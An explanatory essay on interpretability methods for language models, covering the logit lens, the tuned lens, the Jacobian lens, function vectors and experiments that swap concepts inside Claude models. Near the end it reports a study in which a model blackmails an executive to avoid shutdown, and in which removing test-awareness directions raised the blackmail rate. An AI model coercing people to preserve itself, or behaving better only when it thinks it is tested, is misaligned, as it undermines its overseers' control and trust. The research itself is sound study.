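Nelson and colleagues also distinguish two properties. A representation is *statistically* identifiable if every training run arrives at the same one, up to some simple transformation. It is *structurally* identifiable if it also matches the real factors that produced the data. Even a perfect proof of statistical identifiability would show only that all models use the same representation, and people would still have to work out what it encodes.

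### Activations are optimised too

The most important objection to this argument is that training also shapes activations. Gradients flow back through every layer and push each activation to be useful to the layers that follow. In the two-token example, if the text continues with "Paris", moving $h = (2, 1)$ in the direction $(0.27, -0.27)$ would lower the loss. The loss therefore specifies a direction of change for the hidden vector, just as it does for the output.

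*Teleosemantics*, a family of philosophical theories defended by Ruth Millikan and others, holds that a thing represents whatever it was selected to represent. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped ancestors survive. Pumping is therefore its function, and a heart that stops has failed to perform it. On this view, an activation that became common in training because it helped the network deal with horses would represent horses.

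Selection accounts of meaning are attractive because they allow for mistakes. Suppose an activation responds to horses, and also to cows seen at night. If meaning were just correlation, the activation would mean "horse or cow at night" and could never be wrong. If it was selected for detecting horses, it represents a horse in both cases and is wrong about the cow. On these accounts, a component's meaning can also differ from its designer's label. For example, the LSTM is a network with built-in memory cells. "Long Short-Term Memory", the 1997 paper that introduced it, warns that early in training a network tends to use these cells as constant offsets. On a selection account, a cell used this way is an offset, even though it is called a memory cell.

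This refutes the strong claim that activations have no meaning of their own, but it does not show how to read them. For example, in the rotated network the activation is $(-1, 2)$, and for the same text the loss falls if it moves in the direction $(0.27, 0.27)$, which increases both numbers. The training pressure is as strong as before and serves the same purpose, but its direction depends on how the network encodes its activations. The later layers determine what an activation should be, and training changes those layers at the same time. At the output, the target comes from the text and the order of the vocabulary, both of which people knew before training started. A selection account therefore gives both networks the same content, but people still have to investigate each network to find which numbers carry it.

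There are also reasons to doubt the theory itself. If no cows at night appeared in the training data, or if confusing them with horses never raised the loss, selection favoured "horse" and "horse or cow at night" equally, so the training history doesn't determine which one the activation means. Selection also may not work on units as small as one activation. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to improve the final output, so a network could do very well with detectors for odd mixtures of things, provided later layers combine them properly. Superposition suggests that something like this is common.

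Re-encoding also raises a problem for the theory that activations get their meaning from what training selected them to do. An engineer can make the rotated network by multiplying matrices, without any training, so its activations were never selected for anything in their present form. Yet it would be strange if they meant nothing while the original network's activations had meaning, since both networks produce the same outputs through the same internal steps. A defender of the theory can reply that the copy inherits its functions from the original, much as a transplanted heart keeps its function. This seems reasonable, but it implies that the function belongs to a role in the computation, so the particular numbers matter even less.

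Training also doesn't settle what a language model's activations are about, because it rewards predicting text whether or not the text is true. An activation might help a model predict "flat" in a passage by someone who believes the earth is flat. That activation may be about the earth, about what such people write, or about both, and the training loss is the same in each case.

A more modest view defines what an activation means by its effect on the rest of the network, without appealing to selection. If the later layers respond to a cow at night by predicting brown fur and a mane, the network has misidentified the cow as a horse. If they assign probability to both a horse's coat and a cow's patches, "horse or cow at night" is an accurate description of the activation. On this view, calling a direction in a model "the Golden Gate Bridge" is shorthand for a set of predictions, for example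 that the model will fail to name the bridge if someone removes the direction and will keep mentioning it if someone amplifies the direction. Researchers can test these predictions without settling what meaning is, but only after someone has found the direction.

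## Reading middle layers with the output dictionary: the logit lens

We already know what one set of directions in the residual stream means, because the unembedding has a vector for every token in the vocabulary. If a middle-layer activation points in much the same direction as the vector for "Paris", the model may be partway to answering "Paris". The *logit lens* finds such matches without any extra training by treating a middle-layer activation as if it were the last one. It applies the model's final normalisation, then the unembedding, and lists the tokens with the highest logits.

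Let $h_\ell$ be the residual-stream vector after layer $\ell$, let $F_k$ be the update that layer $k$ adds, and let $W_U$ be the unembedding. In a model with $L$ layers, the final logits are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k\Big)$$

and the lens computes

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Applying the logit lens at a given layer amounts to setting all updates from later layers to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). At the last layer no updates remain, so the lens gives the model's actual output. At earlier layers it gives the output the model would have if the later layers did nothing. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) uses the lens in this sense to measure how close the stream is to a state that already gives the answer.

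Suppose the vocabulary is again "Paris" and "Rome", there is no normalisation, and the stream at layer 20 is $(1, 1.5)$. If the remaining layers add $(1, -0.5)$, the final logits are $(2, 1)$, which give "Paris" 73%. But the lens at layer 20 gives "Rome" 62%. The lens correctly converts the layer 20 stream into probabilities, but that stream doesn't yet include what the remaining layers add.

### What the lens showed in GPT-2

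The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, mainly using the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 blocks and a 1,600-dimensional stream. In the earliest layers, the top token was sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland". Later layers gave shallow guesses with the right part of speech or style, then better guesses that gradually settled on the final output, often long before the last layer. Not every position in the text went through all these phases.

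The wrong guesses were often sensible. One test passage was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, which contains the word "autoregressive". After "aut", the middle layers suggested "oreceptor", making "autoreceptor", and later layers changed this to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the middle layers suggested "million", and the final output was a comma, although the abstract has "billion". Even where the top token was still wrong, the model's final top token was usually near the top of the list by the middle layers.

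In GPT-2, the lens returns the input token when applied to the first vector, because the model uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding. After one block, the input token seemed to have disappeared, and the reading already looked more like the final output than the input. Nostalgebraist measured the KL divergence between each layer's reading and the final probabilities, and found one big jump at the first block followed by a smooth approach to the final probabilities.

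A reader's comment led to a correction. KL divergence is not a distance, since it changes when the two distributions swap places. Between a 99/1 split and a 50/50 split, it is 0.64 nats in one direction and 1.61 in the other. A layer can therefore move much closer to the output by this measure without moving equally far from the input. When nostalgebraist measured the divergence from the input instead, the jump remained but was far smaller. The input token's rank also fell quickly, but often only into the hundreds or thousands, still near the top of a list of about 50,000.

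Some input tokens kept much higher ranks than others. In a passage that used the word "plasma" twice in the same phrase, the first "plasma" kept an unusually high rank at its own position. The model later predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but at the position where it made that prediction, the word ranked poorly until the last few layers. The information needed for copying was clearly somewhere in the network all along, but the lens did not find it at that position in earlier layers. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens for later copying, but noted that "G" and "PT" were poorly preserved at their first appearance in the GPT-3 abstract.

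A slightly earlier paper, *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020), found that BERT's output layer could reconstruct the input sentence from any layer's activations, although in training it had received only the last layer's. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, so its target at each position is the word that belongs there, whereas GPT-2's target is the next word. The middle layers of each model therefore resembled that model's own training target. The BERT result is weaker evidence than it seems, because BERT's input and target are mostly the same words and the skip connections would carry them forward anyway.

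### Why the lens works at all

The loss does not require a middle layer to use the output's dictionary. Nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors arbitrarily at each layer. This model would lose no information, but the lens would return gibberish. A standard transformer cannot do exactly this, because its layers share their coordinates with the unembedding. But it can still represent its prediction of the next word in one direction at a middle layer and move it to the output's direction later, and the lens would miss the prediction until then. So the lens's success on GPT-2 still needs an explanation.

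Nostalgebraist suggests two causes. The first is the skip connections, which carry whatever a layer writes through to the end of the network unless a later layer cancels it. If a layer writes its prediction in the output's directions, later layers therefore don't need to translate it. The second is *weight decay*, a common addition to training that penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a computation needs a total change of size 1. The penalty is 1 if one layer makes the whole change, but $4 \times (1/4)^2 = 1/4$ if four layers each make a quarter of it. Weight decay should therefore push training towards many small changes rather than a few big ones.

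Researchers cannot test the role of skip connections by simply deleting them, because a standard transformer then fails to train. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (2023) reports that the loss of a 36-block model without them stuck at around 7.5. It also describes modified attention layers that do train without skip connections, and running the lens on such a model would be a fairer test. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) offers indirect evidence. It describes sending the output of one middle layer of Llama 2 7B straight to a much later one, with no retraining. Scores on many benchmarks fell gradually instead of collapsing, so the middle layers must largely share a code. However, the experiment left the first and last layers in place, so it does not show that the middle layers share that code with the unembedding. The lens does not seem to need attention. *Does Transformer Interpretability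 Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) applies it to recurrent networks and notes that the method conceptually depends only on normalised blocks with skip connections.

The weight-decay explanation remains a conjecture. Nostalgebraist gave no experiment for it and noticed that GPT-2's behaviour partly conflicts with it. If training favours many small changes, the stream should turn gradually from input to output, but GPT-2's first block changes it abruptly.

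#### Iterative refinement

Both suggestions belong to a broader view called *iterative refinement* or iterative inference, in which each layer slightly improves a running guess. Belrose and colleagues adapt an argument that Jastrzębski and others made for image classifiers in 2017. Write $\mathcal{L}(h)$ for the loss that results from applying the output step directly to a stream vector $h$. If each update is small, then

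$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j=i}^{L-1} F_{j+1} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours updates that point against the gradient, and each such update improves the lens reading. But only the whole sum has to be negative, so a layer could make the reading worse if this helped a later layer improve it much more.

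Belrose and colleagues measured the angle between updates and gradients in Pythia 6.9B on about 16 million tokens. At every layer the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time, as expected if layers refine the guess. Its size never exceeded 0.05, which is small but far more than chance would give in a space of 8 million dimensions, where random vectors rarely reach 0.0006. At a cosine of 0.05, only 0.25% of an update's squared length lies along the gradient. The layers do improve the guess, but nearly all of each update does something else, at least in the short run.

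They also deleted each of the model's 32 layers in turn. Removing the first greatly increased the loss, while removing any other hardly changed it. This is consistent with the first layer making a large change and the later layers making small, similar ones, which is roughly what the lens showed in GPT-2.

Other results look less gradual. In a 28-layer model, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that the lens probability of a particular target word stayed near zero up to layer 21 and then rose steeply. This need not contradict refinement, because a steady rise in a token's logit can produce a steep rise in its softmax probability. If the logit climbs evenly from 10 below its only rival to 5 above, the token's probability is still under 1% when its logit is 5 below, reaches 50% when the two logits are equal, and ends above 99%. Ranks and logits show the early part of such a climb better than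 probabilities do.

#### Shared embeddings

Another possible explanation is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so the stream starts and finishes in the same dictionary. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) compared the shared matrix of one OLMo-1B model with the separate input and output matrices of another. After the best linear alignment, the shared matrix's vectors had an average cosine of 0.719 with the output matrix and 0.525 with the input matrix. In the first thousand training steps, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix came from its use at the output. When they multiplied the input's share of the gradient by five, the matrix became slightly less like an output matrix, and the cosine at step 10,000 was 0.369 instead of 0.384. This supports their explanation that the output gradient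 causes the bias, though the effect is small and comes from single training runs.

Lopardo and colleagues found that early layers were harder to read in the output's terms in a model with a shared matrix than in one without. Even through a lens with a trained correction for each layer, the reading at the start of the network was about 9.2 bits from the final output in the first model and 7.0 bits in the second. The two models also had somewhat different training data, so the matrix may not account for all of the difference. A shared matrix is neither sufficient nor necessary for the plain lens to work. GPT-Neo-2.7B has one and is a standard example of the lens failing, while the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices, are readable on many tasks.

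Whether a model shares its input and output matrices does matter for explaining why the input token disappears from the lens's output. Without any alignment, the input and output vectors of the same token had an average cosine of 0.012 in the OLMo model with separate matrices. In such a model, there is no reason to expect the lens to show the input token even before the first block, so the token would not be there to disappear in later layers.

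### Where the lens fails

Belrose and colleagues tried the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B with a passage from the abstract of the original transformer paper and found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Nostalgebraist had noticed the problem with the GPT-Neo family in 2021 and tried including the model's last layer in the lens, which helped only partly. The lens also did badly on BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, where the top token was often the *input* token in more than half of the layers, so not all language models discard their input as quickly as GPT-2 does.

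Belrose and colleagues also found that the readings were biased, meaning that their errors did not cancel out across contexts. They averaged the lens probabilities over a large sample of text and compared the result with the average of the final probabilities. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages were 4 to 5 bits apart. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times as large as the other, were only 0.0068 bits apart.

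Setting the remaining updates to zero can produce such a bias by itself. In the earlier example, suppose the layers after 20 add roughly $(1, -0.5)$ for every input. The model still works well because training has taken this constant into account, but every reading at layer 20 puts "Paris" about 1.5 logits too low relative to "Rome". This offset is not evidence that the model first favoured Rome and then switched to Paris. The directions in which activations vary most also drift between layers, often with a sharp change at the last one. One can try to correct both the constant offsets and the drift with training.

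The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, even in models where it otherwise works. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that its top tokens in these layers were mostly outside the 1,000 most frequent, whereas a trained lens on the same activations gave mostly common words. The paper attributes the rare tokens to the logit lens's failure to decode these layers. Someone who saw only the logit lens results could easily conclude that networks start with obscure words.

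The logit lens can also describe an activation only with single tokens from the model's vocabulary. A survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may receive as several tokens. If "photo" ranks high, the model might be about to write "photoperiodism", "photograph" or just "photo". The survey is discussing a newer lens, but the same problem affects every method that lists single tokens. Some information has no token of its own. For example, a model that closes quotation marks correctly must track whether it is inside a quotation, and no token stands for that in the way that "Paris" stands for the city.

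### Vectors that steer a model but cannot be read

A *function vector* is a good test case for information of this kind. To make one, a researcher gives a model several worked examples of a task, such as countries followed by their capitals, records the activation at the last token, and subtracts the average activation for prompts without examples. Adding the resulting vector to the stream on a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples.

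Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, made function vectors for 12 tasks in six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B). The tasks included giving capitals, antonyms, past tenses and the first letter of a word. Each task had eight prompt templates, and each vector came from 15 prompts with examples and 15 without. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the first token of the right answer was among its top ten tokens in more than 10% of cases. Among the 72 combinations of task and model, there were few where the lens succeeded but steering failed, the pattern Nadaf had expected to find, and more where steering succeeded but the lens failed.

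| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

The most striking case was capitals in the base version of Llama. Adding the vector at layer 4 gave an accuracy of 0.880 (0.665 averaged over templates), while the lens never scored above 0.056. Nadaf concludes that the vectors act through parts of the activation space that the unembedding cannot read.

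The numbers for this case do not fully support that conclusion. Nadaf ran the lens on prompts without the added vector, and its best score, 0.056, came at layer 32, the model's last layer. There the lens gives the model's own output, so the low score mostly shows that, by this scoring, the unsteered model was not about to name the capital. The two scores also measure different things. Steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens succeeded only if it gave the answer's first token as the next token.

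Nadaf also ran the lens after adding the vector, which is a fairer comparison. In the base version of Llama, the highest score for capitals at any layer was then 0.078. This is puzzling, because a model that answers correctly straight away must show the answer at its last layer. Perhaps the answer usually came a token or two later, or perhaps the scoring looked for the wrong token, since "Paris" with and without a leading space are different vocabulary items. Either way, some of the gap comes from the scoring. Mistral behaved as expected. When the instruction-tuned version named the colours of objects, the lens score rose from 0.012 without the vector to 0.918 with it.

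Nadaf also tried stronger methods of reading the unsteered activations. A simple trained correction to the lens closed only one of the 14 gaps counted in that test. A small neural network trained to name the answer recovered 5 of the 10 cases in the table. To guard against lucky guessing, Nadaf trained a second network on shuffled answers and required the first to do clearly better. This mattered for object colours, where the first network scored above 0.82 on every model, but the shuffled version did as well or better by naming common colours. For first letters in the instruction-tuned Gemma, the network scored 0.912, against 0.346 for the shuffled version and 0.081 for the lens. The activations certainly contained the information, but a trained network learns whatever labels it gets, so it would also have succeeded if the lens test had used the wrong token.

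Nadaf's most robust finding came from putting the vectors themselves through the unembedding. The top 50 tokens were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aday", even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. This is to be expected, because the same vector makes the model answer "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy and cannot contain either answer. It has to contain something like "name the capital", which later layers carry out. So an activation can control what a model says without resembling any word the model is about to say.

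### What a high-ranked token shows

Training gives the output probabilities their meaning, and the lens shows that some of this meaning extends to earlier layers, though it weakens with distance from the loss. The last vector goes straight into the unembedding, a late vector has a few updates left, and an early vector may serve mainly as input to later computations. Belrose and colleagues measured this by replacing part of the stream in Pythia 160M with the same part from another text. They compared the change in the lens reading with the change in the final output, and the two agreed better at later layers. A lens probability of 0.7 at layer 20 also lacks the numerical meaning of a final probability of 0.7, because only the final one had a target in training. The biases in GPT-Neo show how far off a lens probability can be.

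When the lens ranks a token highly, the activation pushes up that token's final logit relative to most others, because the skip connections carry the activation to the end. Later layers often cancel this push. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, models were told to avoid a word that the prompt strongly suggested. When they succeeded, the word's lens probability still climbed until about layer 25 of 28, so someone reading only that layer would have wrongly predicted that the model would use the word. The probability then fell to 0.22 by the end, compared with 0.93 without the instruction.

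An activation's direct push on the output also differs from its total effect, which includes everything later layers do in response. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when a layer of attention heads was removed from a language model, a later layer appeared to compensate, so a component's direct push predicted the effect of removing it much less well than one would naively expect. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) placed trained lenses throughout several models and found that the places where a behaviour was easiest to see were not always the best places to change it.

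A low rank is even less informative. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. In GPT-2, "plasma" did not appear as one until the last layers. If "France" ranks high in the middle of a question about the Eiffel Tower, the model may be using the country to work out the answer, or "France" may be a likely word in such a text. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change the activation and see how the answer changes. For example, they could replace the part that reads as "France" with the part that reads as "Italy" and check whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) pairs its lens readings with interventions of this kind on the same activations.

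## Learned translations of activations: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens makes two errors that look correctable. It leaves out whatever the later layers add for every input, and it treats a direction at layer 20 as the same direction at the output, although directions drift between layers. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced the *tuned lens*, which tries to correct both errors by training a small translator for each layer. The *Jacobian lens*, from 2026, gets its translation by measuring how the later layers respond to small changes in an activation. The two lenses often give different readings of the same activation, mainly because only the tuned lens is trained to match the model's output.

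### Fitting a translator to the output

The translator for layer $\ell$ consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$, which together make an *affine map*. The tuned lens applies this map to the activation and then proceeds like the logit lens:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

In the earlier example with "Paris" and "Rome", the stream at layer 20 was $(1, 1.5)$, and the logit lens gave "Rome" 62%. If the remaining layers add $(1, -0.5)$ for every input, the translator can learn $b = (1, -0.5)$. Adding $b$ to the stream gives $(2, 1)$, which gives "Paris" 73%, as in the final output. If the layer stores its prediction in rotated directions, the translator can learn an $A$ that rotates them back.

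Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained the translators to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final probabilities and the reading. Each translator started as the identity, so before training the tuned lens was the same as the logit lens. Because the target was the model's own output and not the token that actually came next, training didn't reward a translator for learning facts about language that the model doesn't know. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

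The tuned lens gave sensible predictions in layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B where the logit lens gave none, and its predictions were much less biased. They also had a lower loss than the logit lens's in every model family tested, which included models with up to 20 billion parameters. A translator trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers too, which suggests that the model's way of representing information changes gradually from layer to layer. Translators fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as translators fitted to Vicuna itself.

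Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on patterns that the model ignores, since a trained translator might do so. They searched for the direction whose removal changed the tuned reading most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed each direction from the model's activations and measured the change in its final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but only a small effect on the model. In their test of replacing part of the stream, the tuned reading also followed the output somewhat better at every layer than the logit lens did.

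These tests show that the tuned lens uses information that affects the output, but not that it describes the step the model has reached. Suppose a direction indicates that a colour will come next. Removing it would change both the tuned reading and the final answer, whether or not the model had already computed which colour.

### A forecast of the output

A tuned-lens probability is supervised, because the translator's loss contains a target for it. If the translator is flexible enough, a reading of 0.7 for "Paris" means that, given this activation, the model's final probability for "Paris" will be 70% on average. The number has a clear meaning, but it is a forecast of the output, so a researcher who wants to know what layer 20 is computing needs a different method.

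Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt asked about the colour of a planet, and the model had to work out that the planet was Mars before it could answer "red". From layer 38 onward (they number layers from 0 to 100 by depth), the tuned lens's top token was "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". "Mars" appeared in some tuned lens readings, but at lower ranks. Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens's translator uses early signs of what kind of token the answer will be, and outputs the most likely token of that kind.

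*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) makes the same objection in a study of a chess network. It looks at "forgotten puzzles", which an earlier layer appears to solve although the final output is wrong. Training a translator to match the final output penalises it for showing this disagreement.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that, in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the vector $b$. The matrix $A$ was close to the identity there, and without $b$ the two lenses gave nearly the same readings. Because $b$ is the same for every input, the improvement contained no information about the particular text, but a constant can still lower the loss. For example, if the model ends up giving "Paris" a probability of 90% in half of all contexts and 30% in the other half, a lens that can't distinguish the two kinds of context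 minimizes its loss by always giving 60%.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* concludes instead that the common words in early tuned readings reflect what the early layers contain. It checked whether the words came from a bias that the translators had learned in training, and its results held up. I expect a constant pull towards the model's average output would produce common words too, so common words alone cannot settle the question. Removing $b$ is the more direct test, at least for Sonnet 4.5.

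The difference between forecasting an answer and finding it also matters for steering. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used lenses to choose the layer of Gemma-2-2B at which to add a steering vector. The tuned lens made the middle layers much more readable. On geography questions, it scored 0.698 at layer 22, compared with 0.260 for the logit lens. But using the logit lens led to the best or nearly the best layer for four of five kinds of task, while using the tuned lens did so for only one. On analogies, the tuned lens led to layer 21 instead of 24, and steering at layer 21 had only 8% of the effect of steering at layer 24.

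Training a lens does not always make its readings clearer. *LatentLens* (2026) applied the tuned lens to image patches inside four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. The tuned lens improved on the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one pairing and did worse in the other three.

### Averaging the model's own slopes

The Jacobian lens has no output target. A *Jacobian* is a table of slopes. Here it gives the change in each number of the final residual-stream vector for a small change in each number of the layer-$\ell$ vector. Gurnee and colleagues compute these slopes by backpropagation and average them:

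$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\;t\le s}\;\frac{\partial h_L^{(s)}(x)}{\partial h_\ell^{(t)}(x)}$$

Here $h_L$ is the final vector, and the average covers a thousand passages $x$ of ordinary text, every position $t$ in them, and every position $s$ from $t$ onward. It therefore includes effects on words that come much later. The result is one matrix per layer, and the reading is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

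Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity gives the logit lens.

If the later layers rotate every vector by 90 degrees, their Jacobian is that same rotation, so the lens translates the activation correctly. If they instead add $(1, -0.5)$ to every vector, the Jacobian is the identity, because adding a constant doesn't change any slope. The lens then gives "Rome" 62%, as the logit lens does. The Jacobian lens can therefore correct for drifting directions but not for constant offsets.

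It also solves part of the re-encoding problem. If a re-encoded layer holds $Ah$ instead of $h$, with $A$ invertible, the slopes become $JA^{-1}$, and the reading uses

$$(JA^{-1})(Ah) = Jh$$

which is what it used before. A researcher has to recompute the Jacobian for the new network but doesn't need to know which code the network uses. This holds exactly only for linear re-encodings.

#### Why the average matters

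The slopes for a single prompt reflect both what a concept usually leads the model to say and how the model is using it in that prompt. In "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening "spider" would make "8" more likely, but in most other texts it would not. Suppose that, across 100 passages, strengthening the spider direction raises the logit of "8" by 3 in two of them and the logit of "spider" by 1 in twenty. The averages are 0.06 for "8" and 0.2 for "spider", so the averaged lens labels the direction "spider".

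Including later positions matters too. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked to review the work, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that considers only the next token would probably miss it. Nanda notes that versions of the Jacobian lens limited to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens in the paper's tests.

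#### Slopes and regression

Nanda also explains why slopes might work better than a translator fitted by regression. The regression uses the current activation to predict what the model will represent at the end, so it includes associated ideas that later layers have yet to compute. A slope measures the effect of a tiny increase in one concept, so it is less likely to include those ideas.

However, Stein's lemma implies that the average slope equals the slope of the best-fitting line if the inputs follow a bell curve and fully determine the output. For example, both slopes of the function $x^3$ are 3 if $x$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If $x$ is always 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) therefore treats the averaged Jacobian as an approximation to the best linear reading, with errors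 that grow as the layers get further apart.

Real activations don't follow a bell curve, and the final vector also depends on other positions in the text. If "spider" at one position usually occurs with "legs" at another, a regression may attribute the eventual "8" to the spider activation. The Jacobian avoids this error by holding the other position fixed. The tuned lens also differs from an ordinary regression because it is fitted to output probabilities.

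### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to use a specific word that was neither in the prompt nor the next token. The tasks included two-step questions, arithmetic, misspelled words and planned rhymes. For each lens, they counted how often this hidden word ranked near the top at any layer. They then removed the word's direction from the activations, or swapped it with another word's, to see how much the model's output changed.

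| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation of the activation | None | Map fitted to the final output | Average slopes of the later layers |
| Finding the unspoken word | Second | Worst | Best on all six sets |
| Effect of removing its direction, two-step questions | About half the Jacobian lens's | About half the Jacobian lens's | Largest |
| Changing the answer by a swap | Less often | Less often | Most often |
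| Predicting the next token | Second in most layers | Best | Worst in most layers |

The lenses rank in nearly the opposite order on next-token prediction and on unspoken words, so a lens that predicts the output well may not show intermediate steps well. The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and on passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and larger on the other four sets.

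The tests suit the Jacobian lens. Every hidden word was a single token, and in two of the sets the next token was only a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict that token could hardly find the hidden word. The tests are a fair way to check whether a lens shows unspoken steps, but the near-zero scores on those two sets are little evidence about how useful the tuned lens is for other purposes. As *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out, nobody fits the Jacobian lens to a decoding goal, so places where it fails may also reveal something about the architecture.

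### Changing the unspoken step

Each token has its own direction at each layer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the direction of token $w$ as $J_\ell^\top \Gamma^\top u_w$, where $u_w$ is the token's vector in the unembedding and $\Gamma$ holds the gains of the final normalisation. To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each direction an activation contains and exchange the two amounts, leaving everything at right angles to both directions unchanged.

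Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations, its answer changed from 8 to 6, though neither animal appears in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, to check whether the first swap changed the answer directly because the spider direction already contains some "8". Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal first and computes the number later. It also makes it less likely that the tuned lens's early answers, such as "red" at layer 38, show that the model has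 finished the calculation.

A swap can also change a plan. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". After "fight" was swapped for "light", the model wrote "morning light", changing "coming" to "morning" to suit the new ending.

#### The readable part of a concept

To measure how much of a concept these directions capture, Gurnee and colleagues prompted the model with "Tell me about [concept]" for each concept. They recorded the activation just before the reply, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and approximated the resulting vector with a positive combination of 16 lens directions. This readable part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

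Next, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped the item for another using the readable part of the concept vectors, the rest of those vectors, or the pure lens directions. The new item reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials with the readable part, 5% with the rest, and 88% with the pure lens directions.

The experiment scaled every change to the same size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so scaling made it nearly four times stronger relative to the rest. The result shows that the readable directions are much more effective for their size, but it does not mean that 6–7% of the vector produces most of the effect at its natural strength. Since these directions are chosen by their effect on output words, we should expect them to be good at changing which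 word the model says.

A second experiment avoids part of this problem, because the swapped concept was an unspoken step in a two-step question. Swapping the readable part, which contained about 10–15% of the variance, changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 28%. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the rest but held the readable part at its original values throughout the network, the success rate fell to 6%. The rest apparently has most of its effect by changing the readable part in later layers.

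#### What the model does without it

A concept can appear in the lens without affecting the model's current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readings about equally often in both kinds of task, so its presence did not show whether the model was using it.

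They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy fell almost to zero on two-step questions but hardly changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment judgements. About 25 lens directions were active at any one position, and together they explained less than 10% of the activation's variance. So even with a better translation, most of what a middle layer contains remains outside the output dictionary.

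The most disputed experiment placed Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. While the model was still reading the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the directions for words about tests and fiction, the model described the scenario as a test in its reasoning 3% of the time instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. Nanda finds the readings persuasive but is more hesitant about the removal, because it may only have made the model less likely to write such words, and the words it writes affect what it does next.

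### Why concepts might share directions with output words

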